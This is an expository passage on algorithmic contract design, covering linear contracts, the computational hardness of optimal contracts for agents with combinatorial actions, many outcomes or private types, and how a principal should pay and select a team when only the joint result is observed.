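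Another standard is the regret of a single contract, which is how much less the principal earns than she would have earned had she known the agent's costs. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024) finds that linear contracts are not enough to achieve the lowest worst-case regret. The best contracts in that setting need no randomness, though, and one step of the proof still makes a contract more linear to protect it against every possible cost. So the theorems about linear contracts depend partly on the standard, but tying pay to the principal's reward helps under both.

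In 1987 Holmström and Paul Milgrom defended linear contracts without relying on worst cases. They studied an agent who works over a period of time and can see his results so far. If he gets a bonus for reaching a quota, he can stop trying once he reaches it, or once it is out of reach. A fixed share gives him the same reason to work at every moment, and in their model the best contract is linear. They suspected that the real explanation for the popularity of linear contracts was "the great robustness of linear rules based on aggregates", and that no traditional model, in which the principal assigns probabilities to everything she does not know, could capture this effectively. Alon and colleagues partly capture this robustness with such a model, but their linear contracts are usually only near-optimal, and only when the principal is unsure enough about the agent's costs.

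## When is the best contract for a single agent too hard to compute?

A principal can find the best contract by solving one linear program per action, with one unknown payment per outcome. This is fast if she can list the actions and outcomes, but there are often too many. An agent who decides separately whether to do each of thirty tasks has $2^{30}$ possible actions, over a billion. There are just as many possible outcomes if the result has thirty yes-or-no features. And if agents differ in ways she can't see, she has to plan for every combination of actions the different agents might take.

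Researchers have proved that each of these cases can be hard. Most of the proofs assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but a few need no unproven assumption. Some show only that finding the exact optimum is hard, and missing it may reduce the principal's profit very little. Others show that even getting close to the optimum is hard.

### An agent who can combine actions

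In *Combinatorial Contracts* (2021), Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim let the agent take any subset $S$ of $n$ actions. The project succeeds with probability $f(S)$, and the costs of the actions add up. Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth 0, so the best contract pays a share $\alpha$ on success and nothing on failure. The agent then solves

$$\max_S\ \ \alpha f(S) - \sum_{j \in S} c_j .$$

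Dividing by $\alpha$ doesn't change which set is best, so the agent wants the set with the highest value $f(S)$ minus its total price, where action $j$ has the price $c_j/\alpha$. Finding the best set at given prices is called a demand query. A higher share $\alpha$ lowers the price of every action.

The function $f$ has $2^n$ values, too many for an algorithm to read. Researchers therefore let the algorithm query $f$, and they count the queries. The simplest kind, a value query, returns $f(S)$ for one set $S$.

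In the easiest case, each action adds a fixed amount to the success probability. Suppose action 1 adds 0.3 and costs 0.03, and action 2 adds 0.5 and costs 0.2. If the agent's share is $\alpha$, he takes action 1 when $0.3\alpha \ge 0.03$, or $\alpha \ge 0.1$, and action 2 when $0.5\alpha \ge 0.2$, or $\alpha \ge 0.4$. The principal keeps $0.9 \cdot 0.3 = 0.27$ at a share of 0.1 and $0.6 \cdot 0.8 = 0.48$ at a share of 0.4, so she offers 0.4. With $n$ such actions, she has only $n$ critical values to check, even though there are $2^n$ sets of actions.

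The agent's choices are less orderly when actions overlap. The survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) gives an example with three actions that cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125. Action 3 always adds 0.25. Actions 1 and 2 achieve 0.25 and 0.5 alone, but only 0.55 together.

| share from | agent takes | success probability | principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | action 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
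| 0.1 | action 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | actions 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | all three | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The agent drops action 1 at a share of 0.1 and takes it again at 0.25, so three actions produce four critical values. The principal's best choice is to offer 0.1, at which the agent takes only action 2.

### Two conditions for a fast algorithm

The optimal share is always a critical value. The principal can therefore find it efficiently if there are few critical values (at most some fixed power of $n$) and she can answer demand queries quickly, even if she doesn't know the critical values in advance. In the example, the agent does nothing at a share of 0 and everything at a share of 1. He is indifferent between these two sets at a share of $0.175/0.8$, about 0.22. But at 0.22 he prefers action 2 alone, so he must switch at least once below 0.22 and at least once above. The principal repeats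 this comparison on both sides. When no third set beats the two she is comparing, the share at which they tie is a critical value. The number of demand queries she needs grows in proportion to the number of critical values.

Gross substitutes functions meet both conditions. A success probability function is gross substitutes exactly when a greedy algorithm finds the best set of actions at any prices. The algorithm keeps adding the action whose extra value most exceeds its price, and stops when no remaining action is worth its price. It answers a demand query with at most roughly $n^2$ value queries.

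There are also few critical values, because a rising share can change the agent's set only by adding an action or swapping one for a costlier one. If the actions are numbered from 1 for the cheapest to $n$ for the most expensive, the sum of the numbers in his set rises by at least 1 at every switch and never exceeds $n(n+1)/2$, so there are at most that many switches. In the table, the sum goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 6. So *Combinatorial Contracts* gives an algorithm that finds the exact optimum with polynomially many value queries.

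Actions can also reinforce each other. A function is supermodular if an action adds more when the agent is already doing more. Suppose either of two actions achieves 0.1 alone, both together achieve 0.8, and each costs 0.1. The agent does nothing below a share of 0.25 and takes both actions at or above it, so the principal offers 0.25 and keeps 0.6. With supermodular rewards, a higher share never makes the agent drop an action, because each action he keeps makes the others more worthwhile, so there are at most $n$ critical values. His best set of actions is also easy to find, using long-known methods for maximising supermodular functions. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (Deo-Campo Vuong, Dughmi and colleagues, 2023) gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for this case.

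Whether actions replace each other or need each other therefore doesn't determine whether the best contract is easy to compute. Feldman describes a class called ultra functions, which contains all gross substitutes functions and some with reinforcing actions. For this class, the greedy algorithm must keep adding actions even after one has cost more than it brought in, because a later action may make up for the loss. It then chooses the best of the sets it passed through. The bound on the number of critical values is again of order $n^2$.

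### Why diminishing returns are not enough

A function is submodular if an action adds less when the agent is already doing more. Every gross substitutes function is submodular, but submodularity alone isn't enough for a fast algorithm that finds the best contract.

Suppose a marketing campaign can reach twenty groups of customers, and its chance of success is the fraction it reaches. Action 1 reaches eight groups, action 2 reaches eight others, and action 3 reaches ten, five of them from action 1's groups and five from action 2's. Each action costs 0.1, and the agent's share is 1/2. A greedy agent starts with action 3, which earns him $0.25 - 0.1 = 0.15$, while either of the others would earn him 0.1. Adding action 1 or 2 would then bring in only 0.075 and cost 0.1, so he stops. But actions 1 and 2 together would earn him 0.2. With three actions he can compare all eight sets, but with sixty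 there are too many sets to compare, and no known method is fast in the worst case.

*Combinatorial Contracts* proves that the optimal contract is NP-hard to compute for submodular $f$. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. It converts any subset sum problem into a contract problem in which only two shares could be optimal. To tell which is better, the principal has to work out what the agent would do at each, which is as hard as subset sum.

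The agent's problem is also hard here. If no fast algorithm can find his best set, he probably can't find it either, so it is doubtful that he would respond to a contract as the model assumes. The mathematical result still holds, but it is a weaker warning about real contracts.

Even a nearly optimal contract can be too hard to compute if the algorithm can only make value queries. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger showed in 2024 that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any constant fraction of the optimum for submodular $f$, unless P = NP. Their proof uses campaigns like the one above, in which it is hard to tell whether a few actions reach everyone or whether only a much larger set comes close. For XOS functions, a wider class in which $f(S)$ is the highest of several additive scores, no such algorithm can guarantee a ratio much better than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of actions.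 With 10,000 actions, the contract it finds could be worse than the optimum by a factor of nearly 100.

### What remains hard when the agent's choice is easy to predict

If the principal has a tool that answers any demand query at once, she can get as close to the optimum as she likes. The success probability never falls as the agent's share rises, so a share slightly above the best one costs her only a little. Suppose she tests shares spaced so that each leaves her 5% less of the reward than the one before. About ninety tests cover the range from 0 to 0.99, and at least one of these shares earns her 95% or more of what the best share in that range would.

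The best share may be much closer to 1 than 0.99, and a simple list of this kind could then become very long. To deal with this, Dütting and colleagues use the result that the best share earns at least the highest welfare divided by the number of actions, which here is $2^n$ because each set counts as one action. Their method needs on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon$ queries and loses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. It works for every $f$ that never falls when the agent does more.

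The exact optimum remains out of reach. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *The Query Complexity of Contracts*, prove that any algorithm that finds it for every submodular $f$ needs exponentially many demand queries. Their starting point is a problem in which every set of actions is the agent's best response to some share, and all of these shares earn the principal the same amount. Action $i$ costs $2^{i-1}$, so every set has a different total cost. With two actions, and with rewards scaled up so that doing nothing brings in 1, it looks like this:

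| agent takes | cost | expected reward | from share | principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| action 1 | 1 | 2.62 | 0.618 | 1 |
| action 2 | 2 | 3.96 | 0.747 | 1 |
| both | 3 | 5.19 | 0.807 | 1 |

With $n$ actions, the table has $2^n$ rows. Raising the reward of one secret set by a tiny amount makes the share that goes with that set the only optimal one, so finding the best contract means finding the set. Only a value query on that exact set reveals it, so the search takes at least $2^{n-2}$ queries on average, or about 280 trillion with fifty actions.

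Even with demand queries, each of which searches all the sets at once, the principal needs exponentially many queries. At any prices, at most about $n^2$ sets come close enough to the best for the tiny bonus to matter. The principal can identify these sets without knowing the secret and then check them one by one with value queries, so a demand query reveals no more than about $n^2$ value queries would.

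This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because even an algorithm with unlimited computing time would lack the information it needs. But the result applies only to finding the exact optimum. With the tiny bonus in place, the best share earns the principal barely more than 1, and every other share at which the agent switches earns her 1 or very slightly less. Dütting, Feldman, Yoav Gal-Tzur and Aviad Rubinstein extend the work in a later version for the SODA conference in 2026, *When Contracts Get Complex*. They also consider two parties who each hold part of the problem and can exchange any messages they like, and prove that the parties may still need an exponential amount of communication for several combinations of submodular and supermodular rewards and costs.

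Demand queries are more powerful in other problems. Dütting and colleagues also construct problems in which all sets of a certain size are equally good, except possibly for one that is slightly better. A single demand query at the right prices returns this set, while an algorithm limited to value queries would have to search for it among exponentially many.

The table below summarises what is possible for one agent who combines actions. The limits in the middle column are proved assuming P ≠ NP, while those in the last column are unconditional.

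| success probability | value queries only | with demand queries |
|---|---|---|
| gross substitutes | exact optimum | exact optimum |
| supermodular | exact optimum | exact optimum |
| submodular | no constant ratio | as close as wanted, but not exact |
| XOS | no ratio much better than $\sqrt{n}$ | as close as wanted, but not exact |

### Too many outcomes to list

A principal may face a huge number of outcomes even when the agent has few actions, as with the website owner and her twenty kinds of visitor. *The Complexity of Contracts* studies outcomes made up of many features, where each feature appears independently with a probability that depends on the action. With $n$ actions and $k$ features, $nk$ probabilities determine how likely each of the $2^k$ outcomes is under each action. Some optimal contract pays for at most $n-1$ outcomes, so it is short to write down, but the principal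 still has to find out which outcomes to pay for.

The best contract is easy to compute when the agent has only two actions, working and shirking. The principal rewards the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which she can find one feature at a time. Suppose three features appear independently, with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 if the agent works and 0.5 each if he shirks. The best evidence of work is that the first two appear and the third doesn't. This outcome has probability 0.378 if he works and 0.125 if he shirks, a ratio of about 3. If work costs him 1, a bonus of 3.95 for this outcome alone makes him willing to work, at an expected payment of 1.49. Rewarding only the first feature would require an expected payment of 2.25. With twenty features, she needs twenty comparisons, even though there are over a million outcomes.

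With more actions, the payments have to make the wanted action more attractive than several others at once. An outcome that is good evidence against one alternative may be poor evidence against another, so the principal can no longer decide feature by feature. For a fixed number of actions, though, *The Complexity of Contracts* gives a method for finding a contract that earns the principal at least as much as the optimal one. Under this contract, the wanted action may be worse for the agent than the agent's best action by a small amount $\delta$. The running time grows polynomially in $k$ and $1/\delta$.

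An agent who always takes his best action might then do something else. The principal can guard against this by shifting the payments slightly towards her own rewards, as she would for an agent who responds imperfectly. If $\delta$ is 0.0001 and her profit is around 1, moving each payment 1% of the way towards her reward costs her at most about 2% of that profit.

This breaks down when the number of actions can grow along with the number of features. For any constant $c$, finding a contract that earns at least $1/c$ of the optimum is then NP-hard. Unlike the result on demand queries, this rules out efficient constant-factor approximation, but it assumes P ≠ NP. The hardness holds even if the agent will accept an action slightly worse than his best, as long as the slack is small enough. With a larger, fixed slack, the principal can quickly compute a linear contract that secures a constant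 fraction of the highest welfare.

### Agents of unknown type

Private information makes the problem harder even when the lists of actions and outcomes are short. Suppose a principal hires two kinds of salespeople she can't tell apart. A novice can bring in a new customer, worth 5, at a cost of 2. A veteran can bring in a new customer at no cost, or win back a lost one, worth 9, at a cost of 2. If she pays 2 for a new customer, the novice works, but the veteran can also earn that 2 at no cost, so she has to offer him 4 to win back a lost one. If she pays nothing for new customers, the novice won't work, but 2 is enough for the veteran to win back a lost one.

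If novices and veterans are equally common, the principal earns the most by motivating both, keeping 4 on average compared with 3.5 if she motivates only veterans. If fewer than 40% are novices, she earns more by motivating only veterans. With many types, motivating one group can change what it costs to motivate the others.

Suppose there are $K$ types with $n$ actions each. Once the principal decides which action each type should take, a linear program finds the best payments for that plan. But there are $n^K$ plans, each with its own program. With ten actions, three types require only 1,000 programs, but thirty types require $10^{30}$, far too many to solve. The problem is also easy if the only outcomes are success and failure, because the principal then chooses a single share and has at most $nK$ critical values to check.

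In general, the best contract is hard even to approximate. Guru Guruganesh, Jon Schneider and Joshua Wang showed in 2021 that, for some constant c > 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of c unless P = NP. This holds both for a single contract and for a menu from which each type picks its own. *Bayesian Agency*, by Matteo Castiglioni, Alberto Marchesi and Nicola Gatti, strengthens the result for a single contract by showing that even a ratio that grows more slowly than the number of types is NP-hard to guarantee.

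The same three authors then found that menus become tractable if the principal randomises. In their 2022 model, the agent reports a type, the principal draws a contract from a lottery she announced in advance for that type, and the agent sees the contract before choosing an action. The hard step disappears because she no longer has to commit each type to one action. For each reported type $\theta$ and action $i$, let $x_{\theta i}$ be the probability that she draws a contract meant to induce action $i$, and let $t_j$ be what this contract pays for outcome $j$. Her expected payment contains the product $x_{\theta i}t_j$, which is not linear, but if she treats each product as a single unknown, the payments, the agent's gain from honesty and his gain from lying are all linear in the unknowns.

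An agent who lies about his type could choose a different action for each contract he might draw, so the program has an extra unknown for each possible lie and contract. The result is one linear program instead of $n^K$. With ten types, ten actions and ten outcomes, it has a few thousand unknowns, whereas there are ten billion separate plans.

The program can give the product $x_{\theta i}t_j$ a positive value while setting the probability to zero. No real lottery can do this, but the principal can get as close as she likes by paying 1,000 with probability one in a thousand, or a million with probability one in a million. This is why Castiglioni and his co-authors promise a menu arbitrarily close to the best rather than the best menu itself. The method also relies heavily on the agent caring only about the average payment and on the principal being able to pay the rare prize.

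Finding a nearly optimal contract is essentially no easier when agents differ only in a single number, such as their cost per unit of effort, than when they differ in many ways. In auction design, by contrast, bidders with one private number are often far easier to handle than bidders with many. In 2025 Castiglioni and four co-authors showed how to convert any contract problem in which types differ in many ways into one in which they differ only in cost per unit of effort. A nearly optimal solution to the converted problem yields a nearly optimal solution to the original, so an efficient algorithm for the cost-only problem would also solve the general one.

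This is consistent with the guarantees that Alon and colleagues proved for linear contracts when the agent's type is a single number. Those guarantees require enough uncertainty about costs, and the best share in a linear contract is easy to compute, so the hard problems must be ones without that much uncertainty.

### What a designer can look for

The most useful thing for a designer to know is how the agent's actions affect one another. She can compute the best share exactly if the actions all reinforce each other, or if they compete in a way that satisfies the gross substitutes condition. If the actions merely overlap, as in the marketing campaign, the best share may be too hard to compute exactly.

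The principal doesn't have to prove which class her problem belongs to. She can search for the critical values using only a way to predict what the agent would do at a given share, and the search finishes quickly when there are few critical values. If it takes too long, she can stop and test a list of shares instead, giving up a few percent of the best possible profit.

When results are complicated, the number of actions matters more than the number of outcomes. A designer who can reduce the agent's realistic choices to a handful, such as careful work and two or three known shortcuts, can use every feature of the result as evidence. When agents differ, she should look for a small number of types or pay on a single yes-or-no result. She can keep the number of types down by treating similar agents as one type. Some of those agents may be tempted by an action that is slightly better for them,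 but shifting the payments slightly towards her own rewards protects her against this.

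## How should a team be paid when only the joint result is seen?

When several people work on one project, it may be hard to tell from the result what each of them did. Each has a reason to leave the work to the others, because he collects his share of the reward either way and saves the effort. Economists call this free riding, and Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper on moral hazard in teams is the classic treatment. Computer scientists later asked which people a principal should put on the team, and how to find them when there are too many possible teams to compare.

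### The smallest share that keeps an agent working

In the basic model, each of $n$ agents either works, at a cost of $c_i$, or shirks at no cost. If the set $S$ of agents works, the project succeeds with probability $f(S)$. If nobody works, it fails. Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure 0. She cannot tell who worked, so she promises agent $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of the reward whether or not he worked. She wants the agents in $S$ to work in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only his own choice.

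If the rest of $S$ works, agent $i$ expects $\alpha_i f(S) - c_i$ from working and $\alpha_i f(S \setminus \{i\})$ from shirking. He therefore works as long as

$$\alpha_i \ \ge\ \frac{c_i}{f(S) - f(S \setminus \{i\})}.$$

The denominator is his marginal contribution, which is how far the chance of success falls if he alone stops working. The cheapest contract gives each member of $S$ exactly this share and everyone else nothing, so the principal keeps

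$$g(S) = \Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{c_i}{f(S) - f(S \setminus \{i\})}\Bigr) f(S).$$

Suppose a project worth 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 if one worker works and 0.75 if two do, and working costs each of them 0.1. To hire one, the principal offers a share of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and keeps $0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.4$. To hire both, she has to offer each of them $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$, because the second worker raises the probability of success by only 0.25. That leaves her $0.2 \cdot 0.75 = 0.15$, so she hires one, even though welfare would rise from 0.4 to 0.55 if both worked. With a share of 0.4, a worker who shirks while the other works still collects 0.2 on average, so each must be left with at least 0.2 after the cost of working.

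If one person could do both jobs, a single share of 0.4 would be enough because he would have no colleague to free ride on, and the principal would keep 0.45. When jobs overlap like this, giving them to one person can be cheaper than splitting them.

Even giving the workers the whole reward may not get both of them to work. If working costs 0.15 instead, each worker needs a share of 0.6, and the two shares add up to 1.2. Welfare is highest when both work, but no division of the reward makes both willing. Holmström showed that partners who divide everything they earn generally run into this problem.

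Free riding gets worse as the team grows. Suppose there are 100 identical agents, $k$ of them succeed with probability $\sqrt{k}/10$, and working costs each of them 0.0001. (If success is worth a million dollars, that is 100 dollars each.)

| agents working | success probability | shares add up to | principal keeps | welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
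| 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

The principal does best with 25 agents, even though the project then fails half the time. If all 100 worked, success would be certain at a total cost of 0.01, but the last agent adds only half a percentage point to the chance of success, so he would need a very large share to make working worthwhile.

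With more than two possible outcomes, a fixed share for each agent is no longer always optimal. But *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) shows that fixed shares still give the best worst-case guarantee if the principal knows only the expected reward of each team. This extends the result about a single agent whose outcome probabilities are unknown.

### How hard it is to choose the team

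The principal can get almost any set of agents to work if she pays enough and each of them contributes something. But when a single agent combines actions, there are some sets of actions that no share will get him to take. With a team, she has to find the best of $2^n$ candidate sets.

In the original "combinatorial agency" model of Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, each agent has his own part of the project, and his effort makes that part more likely to work. If the project needs every part to work, the best team is easy to compute. If one working part is enough, as in the example with two workers, finding the best team is NP-hard, but Yuval Emek and Michal Feldman showed in 2012 that a principal can efficiently get as close to the optimum as she likes.

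Choosing a team is hard even when the agents' contributions simply add up, whereas for a single agent with such actions there are only $n$ shares to check. Suppose agent $i$ adds $v_i$ to the success probability at a cost of $v_i^2$. He needs a share of $v_i$ to be willing to work, so a team whose contributions total $x$ leaves the principal $(1-x)x$, which is greatest at $x = 1/2$. If the possible contributions are 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.40, she can reach exactly 1/2 by hiring the agents who add 0.10 and 0.40. In general, deciding whether some group adds up to exactly 1/2 is a well-known NP-hard problem.

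The principal can, however, get within any chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. She rounds the contributions to multiples of a small unit, then goes through the agents one at a time, recording the smallest total share that reaches each level of success.

When agents reinforce each other, choosing who should work is computationally easy if one person controls all the actions, but hard if the agents are separate people who must each be given a reason to work. Suppose each pair of agents who know each other adds 0.1 to the success probability, and working costs each agent 0.02. Four agents who all know each other succeed with probability 0.6. Each contributes 0.3 and so needs a share of 0.02/0.3. The four shares total about 0.27, and the principal keeps 0.44. If the four know each other only in a ring, they succeed with probability 0.4,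 each contributes 0.2, and the principal keeps 0.24. She therefore wants a group with many links for its size. Finding the group of a given size with the most links is the densest $k$-subgraph problem, which is notoriously hard. Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues established this connection and proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a constant-factor approximation for supermodular $f$.

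### Using prices to find a good team

For submodular and XOS functions, *Multi-Agent Contracts* gives algorithms that guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum. Such guarantees are hard to obtain because $g$ has little of $f$'s structure. In the example with 100 agents, $f$ rises steadily with team size, while $g$ rises and then falls below zero.

Dütting and colleagues therefore look for a team in which every member contributes a lot relative to his cost. Let $m_i$ be agent $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$, and suppose that $m_i \ge \sqrt{2c_i f(S)}$ for every member. Rearranging this gives

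$$\frac{c_i}{m_i} \ \le\ \frac{m_i}{2f(S)}.$$

The left-hand side is the agent's share. For submodular and XOS functions, the team members' marginal contributions add up to at most $f(S)$, so their shares add up to at most 1/2 and the principal keeps at least half of $f(S)$.

She finds such a team by using prices that nobody pays and that serve only to select agents. Suppose for now that she knows the success probability $F$ of the best team, but not who is in it. She sets the price of agent $i$ at $p_i = \tfrac12\sqrt{c_i F}$ and makes a demand query, which returns the best set $T$ at these prices.

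The best team is affordable at these prices. Its shares $c_i/m_i$ add up to at most 1, since otherwise she would lose money, and its contributions $m_i$ add up to at most $F$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Bigl(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Bigr)^2 \le \Bigl(\sum_i \frac{c_i}{m_i}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i m_i\Bigr) \le F,$$

so the total price of the best team is at most $F/2$. The set $T$ has to do at least as well at these prices, so $f(T)$ is at least $F/2$. Every member of $T$ also contributes at least his price, or the query would have left him out.

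$T$ may still be far too large. In the example with 100 agents, $F$ is 0.5 and the price is about 0.0035. Even the hundredth agent contributes 0.005, so $T$ contains everyone, and paying them all would cost about twice the reward.

The scaling lemma solves this by removing agents until the success probability falls to a chosen level, while keeping the contributions of the remaining agents high. This is simple if $f$ is submodular, because removing one agent never lowers the contributions of the others. In the example, each contribution doubles from 0.005 to 0.01 as the team shrinks from 100 agents to 25. The team of 25 passes the test $m_i \ge \sqrt{2c_i f(S)}$ and happens to be the best team.

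With XOS functions, removing an agent can make the others less useful. Suppose Ann and Bob can each add 0.2 to one approach to a problem, Carl can add 0.3 to another, and the project uses the better approach. With all three, the success probability is 0.4, and Ann contributes 0.1. Once Bob leaves, Carl's approach is better with or without Ann, so she contributes nothing. The algorithm therefore always removes the agent whose contribution has shrunk the most, relative to what he contributed to $T$. Small drops alone can't lower the success probability very far, so at some point every remaining agent contributes at least half of what he contributed to $T$. The algorithm returns that team.

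For XOS functions, the proof removes agents to bring the success probability between $F/64$ and $F/32$. Each remaining agent contributes at least half his price, which is just enough to pass the test, so the principal keeps at least $F/128$. She doesn't need to know $F$, because she can try a short list of guesses. She also tries each agent alone, in case one matters much more than the rest. This guarantees her at least 1/258 of the best possible profit.

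A bound of 1/258 is too weak to satisfy a principal, and the proof does not show how well the method performs on ordinary problems. The bound matters because it does not get worse as the number of agents grows. For submodular functions, a version of the algorithm needs only value queries.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

The bounds below depend on which queries the algorithm can make. When $f$ is submodular and the algorithm can make only value queries, Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger prove in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 70% of the optimum unless P = NP.

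Demand queries let a principal get as close to the optimum as she likes with a single agent, but not with a team. Dütting and colleagues construct a problem with $k$ good agents hidden among about $5k$. Any $k$ agents succeed for certain, so the good team doesn't stand out. But each of its members contributes about $0.59/k$, compared with $0.5/k$ in an ordinary team, because the good team without one member does slightly worse than other teams of $k-1$. With the costs they choose, the principal keeps about 0.79 with the good team and at most about 0.75 with an ordinary one.

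To do better than the ordinary team, the principal has to find a small group that contains more than half of the good agents. Guessing almost never finds one, and demand queries don't help because they look for sets with unusually high values, while these groups have unusually low ones. Any algorithm that guarantees a factor better than 1.03 therefore needs exponentially many queries, whether or not P = NP. The best possible factor for submodular $f$ lies between 1.03 and the much larger constant that the known algorithm achieves.

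Ezra and his co-authors show that, for XOS functions with n agents, no algorithm that makes only polynomially many value queries can guarantee more than a fraction $4n^{-1/6}$ of the optimum. This limit falls slowly as n grows, so even with a million agents it rules out only guarantees above 40%. But the best known method, hiring the single most profitable agent, guarantees only $1/n$ of the optimum.

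The class of subadditive functions is even wider. It requires only that two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve apart. For this class, even with demand queries, no algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than $\sqrt n$. The functions in the proof are very close to submodular, within 3% when there are 10,000 agents. This small difference matters because payments depend on marginal contributions, which can differ enormously between two functions with nearly the same values.

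The table shows the best known ratios, with those that depend on $n$ given up to constant factors. The limits for supermodular functions and the factor of 1.4 for submodular ones assume P ≠ NP.

| success probability | value queries only | with demand queries |
|---|---|---|
| additive | as close as wanted, exact optimum NP-hard | the same |
| gross substitutes | constant factor, exact optimum NP-hard | the same |
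| submodular | constant factor, but not below 1.4 | constant factor, but not below 1.03 |
| XOS | between $n^{1/6}$ and $n$ | constant factor |
| subadditive | between $n^{1/6}$ and $n$ | between $\sqrt n$ and $n$ |
| supermodular | no constant factor | no constant factor |

According to Feldman, nobody yet knows whether a principal can get as close as she wants for gross substitutes.

### Team members with several possible actions

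So far each agent has only chosen whether to work. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, let each agent choose any set from his own list of actions. Their main example has a lead worker, who can do a quick job at a cost of 0.1 or a careful one at a cost of 0.24, and an assistant, who can help at a very small cost, say 0.01. The success probabilities are:

| lead worker does | without assistant's help | with assistant's help |
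|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1/4 |
| quick job | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| careful job | 3/4 | 1 |
| both jobs | 7/8 | 1 |

The best contract gives the lead worker a share of 0.32 and the assistant 0.04. The lead worker does the careful job, the assistant helps, and the principal keeps 0.64. If she stops paying the assistant, the assistant stops helping and the lead worker switches to the quick job. To get the careful job from the lead worker alone, she would have to offer him a share of 0.448, and she would keep 0.414.

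The careful job adds 3/4 with or without the assistant's help. The help overlaps with the quick job, reducing what that job adds from 7/16 to 5/16, so the quick job is more tempting without an assistant. By contrast, when agents only choose whether to work and $f$ is submodular, removing a colleague never makes anyone else work less, and the scaling lemma relies on this.

Dütting and colleagues replace equilibrium with a weaker condition. They call a set of actions subset stable if no agent would gain by dropping some of his own actions, though he might gain by switching to others. Let $S_i$ be agent $i$'s part of a subset-stable set $S$. Since he wouldn't gain by dropping $S_i$, its cost is at most $\alpha_i$ times what it adds to the rest of $S$.

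Suppose the principal doubles every share and adds a tiny amount, and the agents settle on some other equilibrium $S'$. No agent gains by adding $S_i$ to what he does there, so $2\alpha_i$ times what $S_i$ would add to $S'$ is at most the cost of $S_i$. Each $S_i$ would therefore add at most half as much to $S'$ as it adds to the rest of $S$. Summing over the agents and using the submodularity of $f$ gives $f(S) - f(S') \le f(S)/2$. So in every equilibrium under the doubled shares, the team succeeds at least half as often as it would under $S$.

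The principal can therefore look for a subset-stable set $S$ with a high success probability and shares that add up to at most 1/4. The doubled shares add up to at most about 1/2, so she keeps at least about a quarter of $f(S)$. If a single agent accounts for much of the best team's success, she focuses on motivating him. With value and demand queries, this approach gives her a constant fraction of the optimum when $f$ is submodular.

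### The best and the worst equilibrium

Every contract in this model has at least one equilibrium. Consider the quantity

$$f(S) - \sum_i \frac{c(S_i)}{\alpha_i},$$

where $c(S_i)$ is the total cost of agent $i$'s actions. Whenever an agent changes his actions to his own advantage, this quantity rises, so such changes must eventually stop. The set that maximises it is an equilibrium, and the principal can find it with one demand query.

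But the agents may not settle on the equilibrium the principal has in mind. Suppose two workers succeed with probability 0.1 alone and 0.8 together, and working costs each of them 0.1. Shares of 1/7 each are enough to keep both working, and the principal keeps 0.57 on average. Yet if neither works, neither wants to start, since a lone worker would bear the 0.1 cost for only a 10% chance of getting 1/7. To rule this out, she would have to promise one of them the entire reward. So no contract guarantees her a profit, although the 1/7 shares earn her 0.57 if each worker trusts the other to work.

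This can't happen when agents only choose whether to work and $f$ is submodular, apart from ties. If a colleague shirks, an agent's own contribution does not fall, so he has at least as much reason to work. With several actions per agent, it can happen. In the example with the lead worker and the assistant, suppose the shares are just above 0.32 and 0.04. If the lead worker does the quick job, the assistant's help adds only 1/8, and a share of 0.04 is too small to make helping worthwhile. Without help, the lead worker prefers the quick job, so the quick job with no help is a second equilibrium. It leaves the principal 0.28 instead of 0.64.

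Here she can cheaply rule out the worse equilibrium by raising the assistant's share to just over 0.08. He then helps whatever the lead worker does, and she is sure of about 0.60. Feldman notes that in other submodular cases no contract guarantees her more than she gets in the worst equilibrium of the best contract, which may be much less than she gets in its best equilibrium. The constant-factor result is therefore stronger than it looks, because it holds for every equilibrium of the contract the algorithm finds.

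A principal might also benefit from having the agents randomise, or from privately recommending an action to each. For submodular and XOS functions, this can raise her profit by at most a constant factor, so the simpler equilibria are a reasonable benchmark.

### Budgets and equal pay

Many principals also have a limited budget. In the first example, hiring both workers takes 0.8 of the reward, so a principal with a budget of half the reward can hire only one, even if she cares about welfare rather than her own profit.

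Feldman studied such budgets with Yoav Gal-Tzur, Tomasz Ponitka and Maya Schlesinger in work published from 2025 on. When agents only choose whether to work and $f$ is XOS, an algorithm for one goal and budget can be converted, with a constant-factor loss, into an algorithm for another goal and budget. The goals can include profit, welfare and the chance of success. Since a constant-factor algorithm already exists for profit without a budget, one also exists for each of these goals under any budget.

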